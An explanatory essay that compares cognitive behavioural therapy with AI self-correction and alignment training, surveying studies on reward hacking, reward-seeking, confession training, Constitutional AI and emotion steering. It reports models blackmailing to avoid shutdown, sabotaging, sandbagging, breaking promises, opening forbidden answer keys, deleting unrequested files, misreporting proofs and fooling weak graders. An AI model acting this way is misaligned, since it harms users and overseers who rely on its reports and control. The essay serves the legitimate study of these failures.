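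The moral stories had no agreed right answers, so a model that changed its verdict wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore also used arithmetic problems. One model reworked its calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing any new working. That is some evidence of why each model changed its answer, although written working may not show how a model actually reached it. When Huang and Zhang inserted a calculation into the model's earlier turn, the calculation could make the model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

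### How a score can rise without the quality

A client usually comes to therapy for relief, whereas a model is shaped by what its training rewards. If people rate agreement highly, training will make the model more agreeable. The ratings can come from a model's own critiques instead of from people, but they can still be wrong.

Suppose a model writes an essay, scores it out of 10 and revises it to raise the score, but tends to score confident prose too highly.

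1. The critic gives the first draft 5 and comments that the argument is thin and the tone hesitant. A careful human reader would also give it 5.
2. The author adds a better argument and a more confident opening. The critic's score rises to 7 and the reader's to 6.
3. The author has no better arguments left, but it can still make the tone more confident. It removes the remaining doubts, some of which were justified. The critic's score rises to 9 while the reader's falls back to 5.

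This process doesn't require an intention to cheat. Each revision responds to the critic's comments, and once real improvements run out, only changes that exploit the critic's weakness still raise the score. A critic with the author's weights may be especially easy to satisfy, since it tends to accept the author's errors.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this process in essay editing. The same model wrote the essays under one prompt and evaluated them under another, and human raters scored them by the same criteria. The paper defines reward hacking as a divergence between the evaluator's scores and the human raters' scores. The term had usually meant a fault that develops in training, but here the weights stay fixed, and the pressure comes only from the scores and comments in the context.

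In training, an inflated score can also change the model's weights. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a model with 2 billion weights set its own reward. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and rated each from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Training rewarded the ratings only for being valid numbers, so it never directly encouraged generous ratings, but it reinforced answers rated higher than the others for the same prompt. In one run, the model ended up stating that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10".

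Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and the 60 runs turned out very differently from one another. Some produced models that claimed to have feelings, and one produced hyphenated nonsense. Self-scoring without a standard can therefore reinforce almost anything the model happens to rate highly, and it doesn't reliably lead to self-praise.

### Habits that training never rewarded

Training can also strengthen a habit that earns no reward itself. In the earlier example of DeepSeek's method, with 4 of 16 attempts right, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. Suppose the model sometimes thinks about what the grader will check, and does so in three of the four right attempts but only three of the 12 wrong ones. The advantages of the attempts with this habit add up to

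3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ +3.5.

The advantages add up to a positive number, so training tends to make the habit more common, even though the reward depended only on the answers. If the habit had appeared in one right attempt and three wrong ones, the advantages would have canceled out.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea on a simple simulated policy. The reward depended on the quality of an action, not on a separate trait. The trait still became more common during training when it accompanied high-quality actions, and rarer when it accompanied poor ones. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, closely matched the change. A trait that never appeared in any output could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

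Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many tasks. Seeking reward is one of these, because working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task, whereas a trick for passing one set of tests is useless elsewhere. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough.

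### Which authority a model follows

It is hard to tell from ordinary behavior whether a model seeks reward. If the grader rewards honest answers, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions will both answer honestly. Similarly, when a therapist is right, it is hard to tell whether a client agrees out of conviction or to please the therapist. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates following the grader from following developers' intentions by changing what models believe about the grader.

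They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code while users preferred the opposite. Another learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

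grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

The documents had to describe conflicting preferences because, when they described only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to serve the user. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might recognize a test.

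The gap in favor of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training whether the opposing authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between these other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

Højmark and colleagues also tested what models do when honesty conflicts with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could then finish its work only by using it. When a late version of o3 had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version could therefore look very honest in a test if it believed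 the grader was checking for honesty.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows its motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, and models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

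The method detected known differences between models. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. That version's grader gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had also learned to cheat, but less strongly, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

The evidence that training increases reward-seeking is narrower, because it comes from one run of one model family, and the trend was weak or mixed on some coding tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behavior. Højmark and colleagues had warned that these explanations are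 hard to tell apart in a new model with their method.

The danger in self-correction is that a model learns to revise toward what its critic rewards. As long as the critic is right, this looks the same as revising toward the truth.

### Rewarding a confession

One alternative to building a grader that no model can fool is to ask the model afterwards what it did and reward it for an honest report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the model answers a user, a system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

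A separate reward model scores only the honesty and completeness of this report. Its score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task without being caught keeps that reward and can earn another by reporting the cheating.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

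OpenAI used tasks like this to test whether a model would also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. It deliberately trained the model with a weak judge for both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which seemed more accurate even as they became less so. But its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with probabilities in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might again fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that has cheated can point to how it did so, and honesty earns more reward if the judge accepts this evidence more than 50% of the time.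 Even a judge that is easy to fool can therefore reward honesty, as long as the truth is easier to prove than the lie.

This argument is weaker for misconduct that leaves no obvious evidence. A confession that reports no problems, or admits only a trivial one, can be as hard to check as the original answer. A more capable model might also be better at predicting which false reports a judge will accept.

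Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

Most missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. This makes confession much more useful for catching deliberate shortcuts than ordinary errors, such as a false date learned in training.

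Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction. The results were worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases where it failed to confess to sandbagging, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

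Barak and colleagues note that an honest confession can also omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about, though the problem might appear in the model's written reasoning. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. Several of the tests measured the influence of hints or biases rather than misconduct, so they weren't well suited to confessions. But confessions remained effective when the model had answered without written reasoning.

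### Confession and confidentiality

Therapists keep what clients tell them private, with exceptions such as serious danger to someone. This lets a client admit something shameful without risking a job or a friendship. Confession training similarly separates disclosure from punishment.

But developers read the confession to see what the model did, so it isn't private. It is closer to immunity from prosecution, which lets a witness describe a crime to the authorities without being charged for it. Barak and colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, except that the model keeps what it gained from the offense. A therapist would go on to work with the client on the behavior, whereas OpenAI says confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it.

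The protection also depends on how developers use the confessions. If they used confessions to find bad answers and then penalized those answers in training, an honest admission would lower the model's reward on its main task, and the model would again have an incentive to hide misconduct.

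## Whether the change lasts

A client can feel better by the end of a session and a month later be as depressed as before. CBT therapists try to prevent this by teaching skills that clients can use on their own, which is why clients practice between sessions. The problem is more extreme for a model that revises an answer well, because the correction is gone when the next conversation begins.

### Compensating for a belief or losing it

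Beck and Rush write in *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* that antidepressants work only while people take them, whereas the effect of cognitive therapy appears to outlast the treatment. They cite 2013 research by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues. The comparison needs some care because Beck invented the therapy, and the people who recover with it may differ from those who recover on medication. But if the effect does last, something in the client must have changed.

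There are two main accounts of what changes. Suppose the student gets another bad mark a year after therapy. On the first account, "I always fail" still comes to mind, but the student compensates by recognizing it as an overgeneralization and remembering the passes. On the second, the student no longer believes "I am inadequate", so "I always fail" doesn't come to mind or carries little conviction.

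In 1989, the psychologists Jacques Barber and Robert DeRubeis argued that short courses of cognitive therapy work mainly by teaching people to compensate. On the available measures of thinking, people in therapy had changed little more than people on medication, yet they seemed less likely to relapse. If therapy protected them by changing the beliefs these measures covered, their scores should have improved more. However, the measures could have missed a real change in belief. Beck and Rush call cognitive therapy "at least compensatory" and quite possibly curative. *What Changes in Cognitive Therapy for Depression?*, a study of both skills and beliefs, says the nature of the change is still unclear.

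Both accounts have counterparts in models. A model compensates if it still makes the old mistake but has learned to catch it, like the reasoning model that writes 58, then "wait", and then 68. A model that writes 68 straight away doesn't make the mistake at all, which is closer to a change of belief. A system prompt resembles medication, because its effect ends when a developer removes it.

Self-critique training could produce either kind of change, depending on which part of the correction the developers train the model to reproduce.

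### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model to give better first answers. They started with an assistant that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm, and put it through these steps:

1. **Draft.** A user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The model recommends an app for it.
2. **Critique.** An instruction asks the model how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be against the law.
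3. **Revision.** Another instruction asks the model to remove the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking.
4. **Repetition.** The model critiques and revises again, for four rounds in all. Each round uses one of 16 written principles, chosen at random.
5. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers join the original request to each revision and train a model on the results. They mix in ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

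They did this with 182,831 requests, most of which a model had written.

The training examples leave out the harmful draft and the critique, so the new model learns to write corrected answers but gets no practice at correcting itself. It is also a different model from the one that did the correcting, because Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model that had never been an assistant. It is as if one person filled in thought records and another received only the alternative thoughts.

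In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model selected the less harmful one under one of the principles. Bai and colleagues combined these selections with people's ratings of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers, and used its scores as the reward. People wrote the principles and some examples, but they did not label any answers as harmful or harmless.

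Crowdworkers compared the models by talking to two at a time and choosing the better reply at each turn. After fine-tuning alone, the model was less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on people's ratings of harm. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than both, with little loss of helpfulness.

The comparison with human ratings was somewhat unfair. Earlier raters had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", so the model trained on their ratings became evasive. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer replies in which the model explained its objection. Too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance to its refusals, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" when they had asked about something else.

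Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by having models revise their drafts without writing one. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still usually an improvement. The instruction to revise already listed the kinds of content to remove, which may have been enough for a large model. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

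### Practicing the correction

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) presents SCoRe, a method meant to teach a model to compensate for its mistakes. SCoRe trains the model to answer a problem, reconsider without being told whether the answer is right, and answer again.

The researchers first tried a simpler method, training Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own corrections of its answers to mathematics problems. One version kept only the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They also tried each version with added examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table shows repairs and damage as shares of all problems.

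| Training | First accuracy | Repaired | Damaged | Second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 54.0% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
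| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

The first version failed because every example ended in a change, so the model learned to change its answers but not when to leave them alone. The last of the simpler versions had the opposite problem and never corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

One of the two causes Kumar and colleagues identify is that a model's mistakes change as it learns. A model trained on wrong–right pairs got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. With code, the same training let Gemini repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but when it revised its own programs, their accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Tsui later had somewhat more success with fine-tuning on corrections.

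The other cause is that a model can score well without learning to correct anything. It scores just as high on the training problems if it writes the best first answer it can and then repeats it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led to this behavior. The first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

SCoRe's first stage blocks this route. It rewards the second answer while penalizing the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The first answers can't improve much, so the model can earn more only by improving on them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

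bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer).

Here α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2 and a right answer earns 1, the totals for the two answers are:

- wrong, then right: 0 + 1 + 2 = 3
- right, then right: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- wrong, then wrong: 0
- right, then wrong: 1 + 0 − 2 = −1

These totals discourage the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. They also reward a corrected mistake more than two right answers, so a model could in principle score higher by making its first answer worse. There is little sign that this happened. First-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on a coding test.

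On mathematics, reconsidering lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points but raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On the coding test, by contrast, the share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share where it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell only from 4.9% to 3.0%. Removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from reconsidering in mathematics.

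The model practiced on one set of programming problems and improved on another, so the skill transferred to similar tasks. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, on models that are now old, and they needed an answer key during training. Their results don't show whether a model that learns to recheck algebra will also recheck a claim about history, or reconsider before it does something harmful.

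### Advice that carried over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to situations much less like the training. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working for a company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 dilemmas in which the model was tempted to act unethically but did not, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tested how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

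| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning as well | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Examples of good behavior alone taught the model surprisingly little, even about situations almost identical to those in the examples. Adding the reasons for the behavior worked much better. But training on near-copies of the test situations did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehavior. Such training would have made the original problem harder to detect without making the model much safer overall.

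The effects of training on the advice data did carry over to other situations. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asked the model what to do. The model had no tools and faced no threat itself, yet training on this advice changed what it did when it faced the dilemma itself, and produced the best overall result on the audits. Anthropic saw a similar contrast in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

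The data resemble the CBT question "What would you tell a friend who had this thought?" The model works out what someone else should do and later acts that way itself. Kutasov and colleagues credit the reasoning in the advice rather than the change of viewpoint, but their experiments don't separate the two. The advice also went through more rounds of improvement than the near-copies.

In one of those rounds, after drafting each piece of advice, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote its response to fit. Without this step, misbehavior was 19%, barely below the starting point. Bai and colleagues found that critiques added little for large models, but they removed the written critique and kept the revision, while Kutasov and colleagues removed the revision itself. Together, the results suggest that revising produces better training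 data, whether or not the model first writes down what was wrong.

### What the model takes an example to mean

The same good behavior can lead to different conclusions or values. A student reminded that they passed last year might conclude that one bad mark proves little, or only that last year's exams were easy. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then gave them identical training in behavior. Models whose documents described different principles ended up with different values.

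Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents, before teaching it to hold conversations. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

About 12,000 of the stories come close to teaching CBT skills. They show an AI character managing self-criticism, setting boundaries and staying composed in difficult conversations, and they narrate what it thinks and feels. Adding them cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was responsible, since any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. Comparing the two kinds of story would be easy and would test the therapy analogy quite directly.

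There were also signs that the models had not fully absorbed the lessons. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, some therapy clients can recite the alternative thought without believing it. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behavior depended on the name.

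### Further training as a test of relapse

Further training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, but its weights don't drift back on their own over the months, as a client's mood might. Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of further training by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout.

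This result is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior and so reinforced what the documents taught. The equivalent for a therapy client would be a year in which everything went well. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied suggests how strongly such rewards can influence a model.

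Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment covers Anthropic's work as a whole and is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues tried a good deal of training that did not carry over before they found some that did.

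Transfer may be easier when developers can measure the fault precisely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on larger models and improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. But each of the ten faults already had public tests. Developers have no measurements to guide training against faults that nobody has thought to test for, and those are the cases where they would most need good behavior to carry over.

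### Training a model on its own reflections

Clients do much of the work of CBT themselves, on the theory that people hold on to conclusions they reach on their own. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with three small open models in *Open Character Training*. They wanted to give each model a lasting character, such as loving, sarcastic or poetic, and described each character in about ten first-person statements.

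Maiya and colleagues first trained a small model to prefer a larger model's in-character answers to its own. They then had the small model write about itself and trained it on the resulting 10,000 reflections (including biographies that described its beliefs and values) and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides.

To test how well the models kept their character, researchers told them to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given the character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained models mostly stayed in character, and those trained on their own reflections did so more reliably than those that had only imitated a larger model.

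A second test began with an answer from the original, untrained model. The trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". A classifier guessed its character from the response, with these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Imitation only | Imitation and reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The models had a more robust character after reflection, but the reflection may not have been the cause. The models in the right-hand column also had 12,000 more training examples than the others. Maiya and colleagues did not train the other models on the same amount of extra text written in character but without self-description, and they say the mechanism needs more study. Another program judged the characters, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

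Reflection did not make the characters better. One of the 11 characters was malicious and hid harmful suggestions in helpful-sounding advice, and it went through the same training as the others. A therapist hopes that reflection will lead a client to drop a false belief, but a model that writes thousands of pages about its existing character may only become harder to change.

### Traits without a history

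Anthropic trains emotional security and resilience into Claude directly, and Claude Mythos Preview objected to this in interviews. Anthropic's researchers held three long conversations with the model after giving it internal documents about its development and a draft of the system card. One of the concerns it consistently ranked highest was that these traits might be less robust because training had simply instilled them, whereas people usually develop them by reflecting on events in their lives.

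The account of human development behind this concern is doubtful. According to attachment theory, children are born with a temperament and acquire much of their emotional security through repeated interactions with reliably responsive caregivers. A toddler who feels safe has not deliberated about it. Adults can build security later through reflection, as some do in therapy, but most people don't acquire it that way or by being told that they are resilient.

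If that is right, any weakness in instilled traits does not come from a lack of reflection. Fine-tuning on thousands of conversations in which an assistant meets criticism calmly somewhat resembles a child's repeated experience, while training on a document stating that Claude is resilient is closer to telling a child that they are resilient. By this comparison, varied practice should work better than description. Yet Kutasov and colleagues got good results from documents and stories, and poor ones from near-copies that showed only good behavior, so the human pattern is not a reliable guide.

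The model could be repeating claims from its training data about how people mature, so its concern is not evidence that its traits are fragile. Developers could test this by instilling the same trait in two copies of a model, one through descriptions and the other through reflection on difficult conversations, and then giving both the same further training that pressures them to abandon it.

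## Whether reducing distress changes behavior

In Beck's account, easing a person's distress should change what they do, because distress leads to behavior such as avoiding the friend in the hallway. The equivalent claim for a model is that reducing a distress-like state brought on by failure or criticism improves the model's behavior. This claim could be true whether or not the model feels anything.

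Distress in a model could mean distressed wording, such as "I give up", or a pattern in the activations that represents distress. Either can occur without affecting behavior, such as whether the model cheats or abandons a task. A model can produce despairing sentences only because they fit the conversation, and it may represent desperation because it is writing about a desperate character.

### Eight wrong answers in a row

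The clearest examples of distressed wording come from Google's Gemma models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. Some tasks were ordinary questions, such as the capital of France. Others were number puzzles with no solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever reaching 150. The prompt for this puzzle falsely stated that a verified solution existed. Conversations lasted up to eight turns, and most rejections were plain, such as "No, that's not right." Claude Sonnet 4 scored the most negative passage in each response from 0 to 10, and a second model mostly agreed with its scores.

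Gemma 3 27B had a frustration score of 5 or more, which counts as high, in over 70% of its eight-turn runs, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst responses broke down into fragments and rows of crying emojis. Gemini models criticized themselves harshly but stayed coherent.

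Gemma's scores stayed flat when the user said "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, so being stuck was not enough to raise them. Removing Gemma's earlier replies from the conversation also reduced its frustration. About 14% of responses to the puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when Gemma could read those replies. This resembles the cycle of low mood and negative thoughts in Nolen-Hoeksema's theory. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, rechecked the robe problem without any sign of distress.

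The difference between model families seems to come from the later stages of training. Before chatbot training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued the same passages with similar levels of frustration. Chatbot training then raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two.

Reassurance only partly reduced Gemma's frustration. Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and added encouragement to each rejection, for example by saying that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible were "both wins". In three-turn conversations, the average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still showed high frustration.

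Training Gemma to prefer calm answers worked much better. The researchers collected calm answers that Gemma had written with reassurance, deleted the reassurance, and paired them with 280 frustrated answers to the same puzzles. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. This cut high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including ordinary questions that the training had not covered. Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding. Training it only to imitate 650 calm answers did not reduce its frustration, possibly because its answers became longer and left more room for emotional language.

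The preferred answers were calmer but not necessarily more accurate. In one, Gemma reviewed an attempt at the 156 puzzle and attributed its failure to an addition error, although the attempt had used a 2 that the puzzle did not supply. The answer also included "I feel terrible", yet the judge scored it 0 for negative emotion.

The training also didn't teach Gemma to recover from distress. When the researchers started a response with a very distressed passage and let the trained model continue it, 38% of the continuations were still highly frustrated. A therapy client who has learned to question a thought can use that skill after becoming upset, which is often when they need it.

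### Did the training only hide the distress?

Training a model to write calmly could leave the underlying state in place. Soligo and colleagues warn that a more capable model might stay angry at a user in some functional sense, show no sign of it and act on it unpredictably. They ran two tests to see whether the underlying state remained in Gemma after training.

The first test was to train only some of the model's layers. Training only layers 30 to 35, near the middle, was nearly as effective as training all the layers, while training the last 20 did not work well. If the training affected only the choice of words, changing the last layers should have been enough.

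The second test measured how strongly the activations in each layer favored about 1,200 emotion words. In frustrated conversations, the original model's scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above their average in ordinary chat, compared with about 0.5 for the trained model. The original model's scores were already high before the first emotional word appeared.

These results are good evidence that the training did more than change Gemma's final choice of words. However, a measure based on emotion words may mostly detect what the model is about to write and could miss a state unconnected to those words. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because researchers have little besides the text to check their measurements against.

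The tests mostly produced self-criticism, so they don't show whether a calmer Gemma behaves better. There were some hints that distress could affect behavior. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it would stop responding to messages that said "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

### Steering emotions

Researchers can also change an emotion representation directly, much as Lindsey injected concepts. For example, they find a direction for desperation from a model's activations on stories about desperate characters, then steer the model by adding that direction to its activations as it works. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed activation of the target emotion as expected in all nine small models tested.

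The strongest evidence of an effect on behavior comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), they found that steering toward desperation raised a model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% and reward hacking from 5% to 70%. Amplifying a representation of desperation can therefore cause bad behavior.

Similar representations become active without steering. Anthropic found that "desperate" and "frustrated" directions often became more active in Claude Mythos Preview when it repeatedly failed at a task. In one case, a broken tool returned nothing over 847 attempts. The "frustrated" direction peaked early, while the "desperate" direction rose gradually as the model tried stranger workarounds. The model also wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment.

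In another case, the model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The activation of "desperate" rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped when it settled for a trivial version with some variables set to zero. It later confidently presented an incorrect proof, while the activations of "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose. A person can get similar relief from avoiding the friend in the hallway, which also leaves the problem unsolved.

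Anthropic sometimes saw activation along these directions rise before reward hacking, as the CBT account would predict. But running out of honest options might lead a model both to represent desperation and to start cheating, without one causing the other.

Calm can also make the same model behave worse. Anthropic collected coding sessions that contained a destructive action, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked to delete. It cut each session off just before the action and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

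Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think. More thinking helps when the model is about to delete someone's files, but probably not when it has already tried a broken tool hundreds of times.

Steering is also limited evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves. When Anthropic strongly amplified a representation that was active during rule-breaking, the model often refused to break the rule, perhaps because the amplification made the danger more obvious. Jhaveri and colleagues describe another experiment in which steering along a "pain" direction raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. When conversations activated the same direction without steering, the model never made the harmful choice.

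### Rule-breaking after rejection

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether rejection changes the behavior of Gemma 3 27B when it isn't steered. They study "functional welfare", meaning welfare-like behavior and internal processing that vary with how well a model represents itself as doing at its goals. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

In 72 scenarios, Gemma received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies, then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from the answer key, which it opened 38 percentage points more often after rejections.

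Gemma's internal activations predicted misbehavior better than its wording did. Before each opportunity to misbehave, the researchers measured activation patterns that they had linked to frustration and desperation in other conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in either pattern was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehavior. A judge's score for frustrated language did not predict misbehavior, so a monitor that checked only for distressed words would have been little help.

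But the distress may not have caused the cheating. Steering Gemma toward desperation lowered misbehavior by 4.0 percentage points, about the same as steering it in a random direction (4.2 points). The steering was mild, so this is weak evidence that distress doesn't cause cheating.

Rejection also informs the model that its answer is wrong. After seven rejections, even a calm model has a reason to look for the answer elsewhere, but neutral replies give it none. In one case, Gemma wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" before it opened the key. A better control would use replies that make it just as clear that the model is wrong without raising the measures of frustration.

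The effect also appeared only in some behaviors. When Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma arithmetic solutions with a wrong step, it was no worse at correcting them after rejection.

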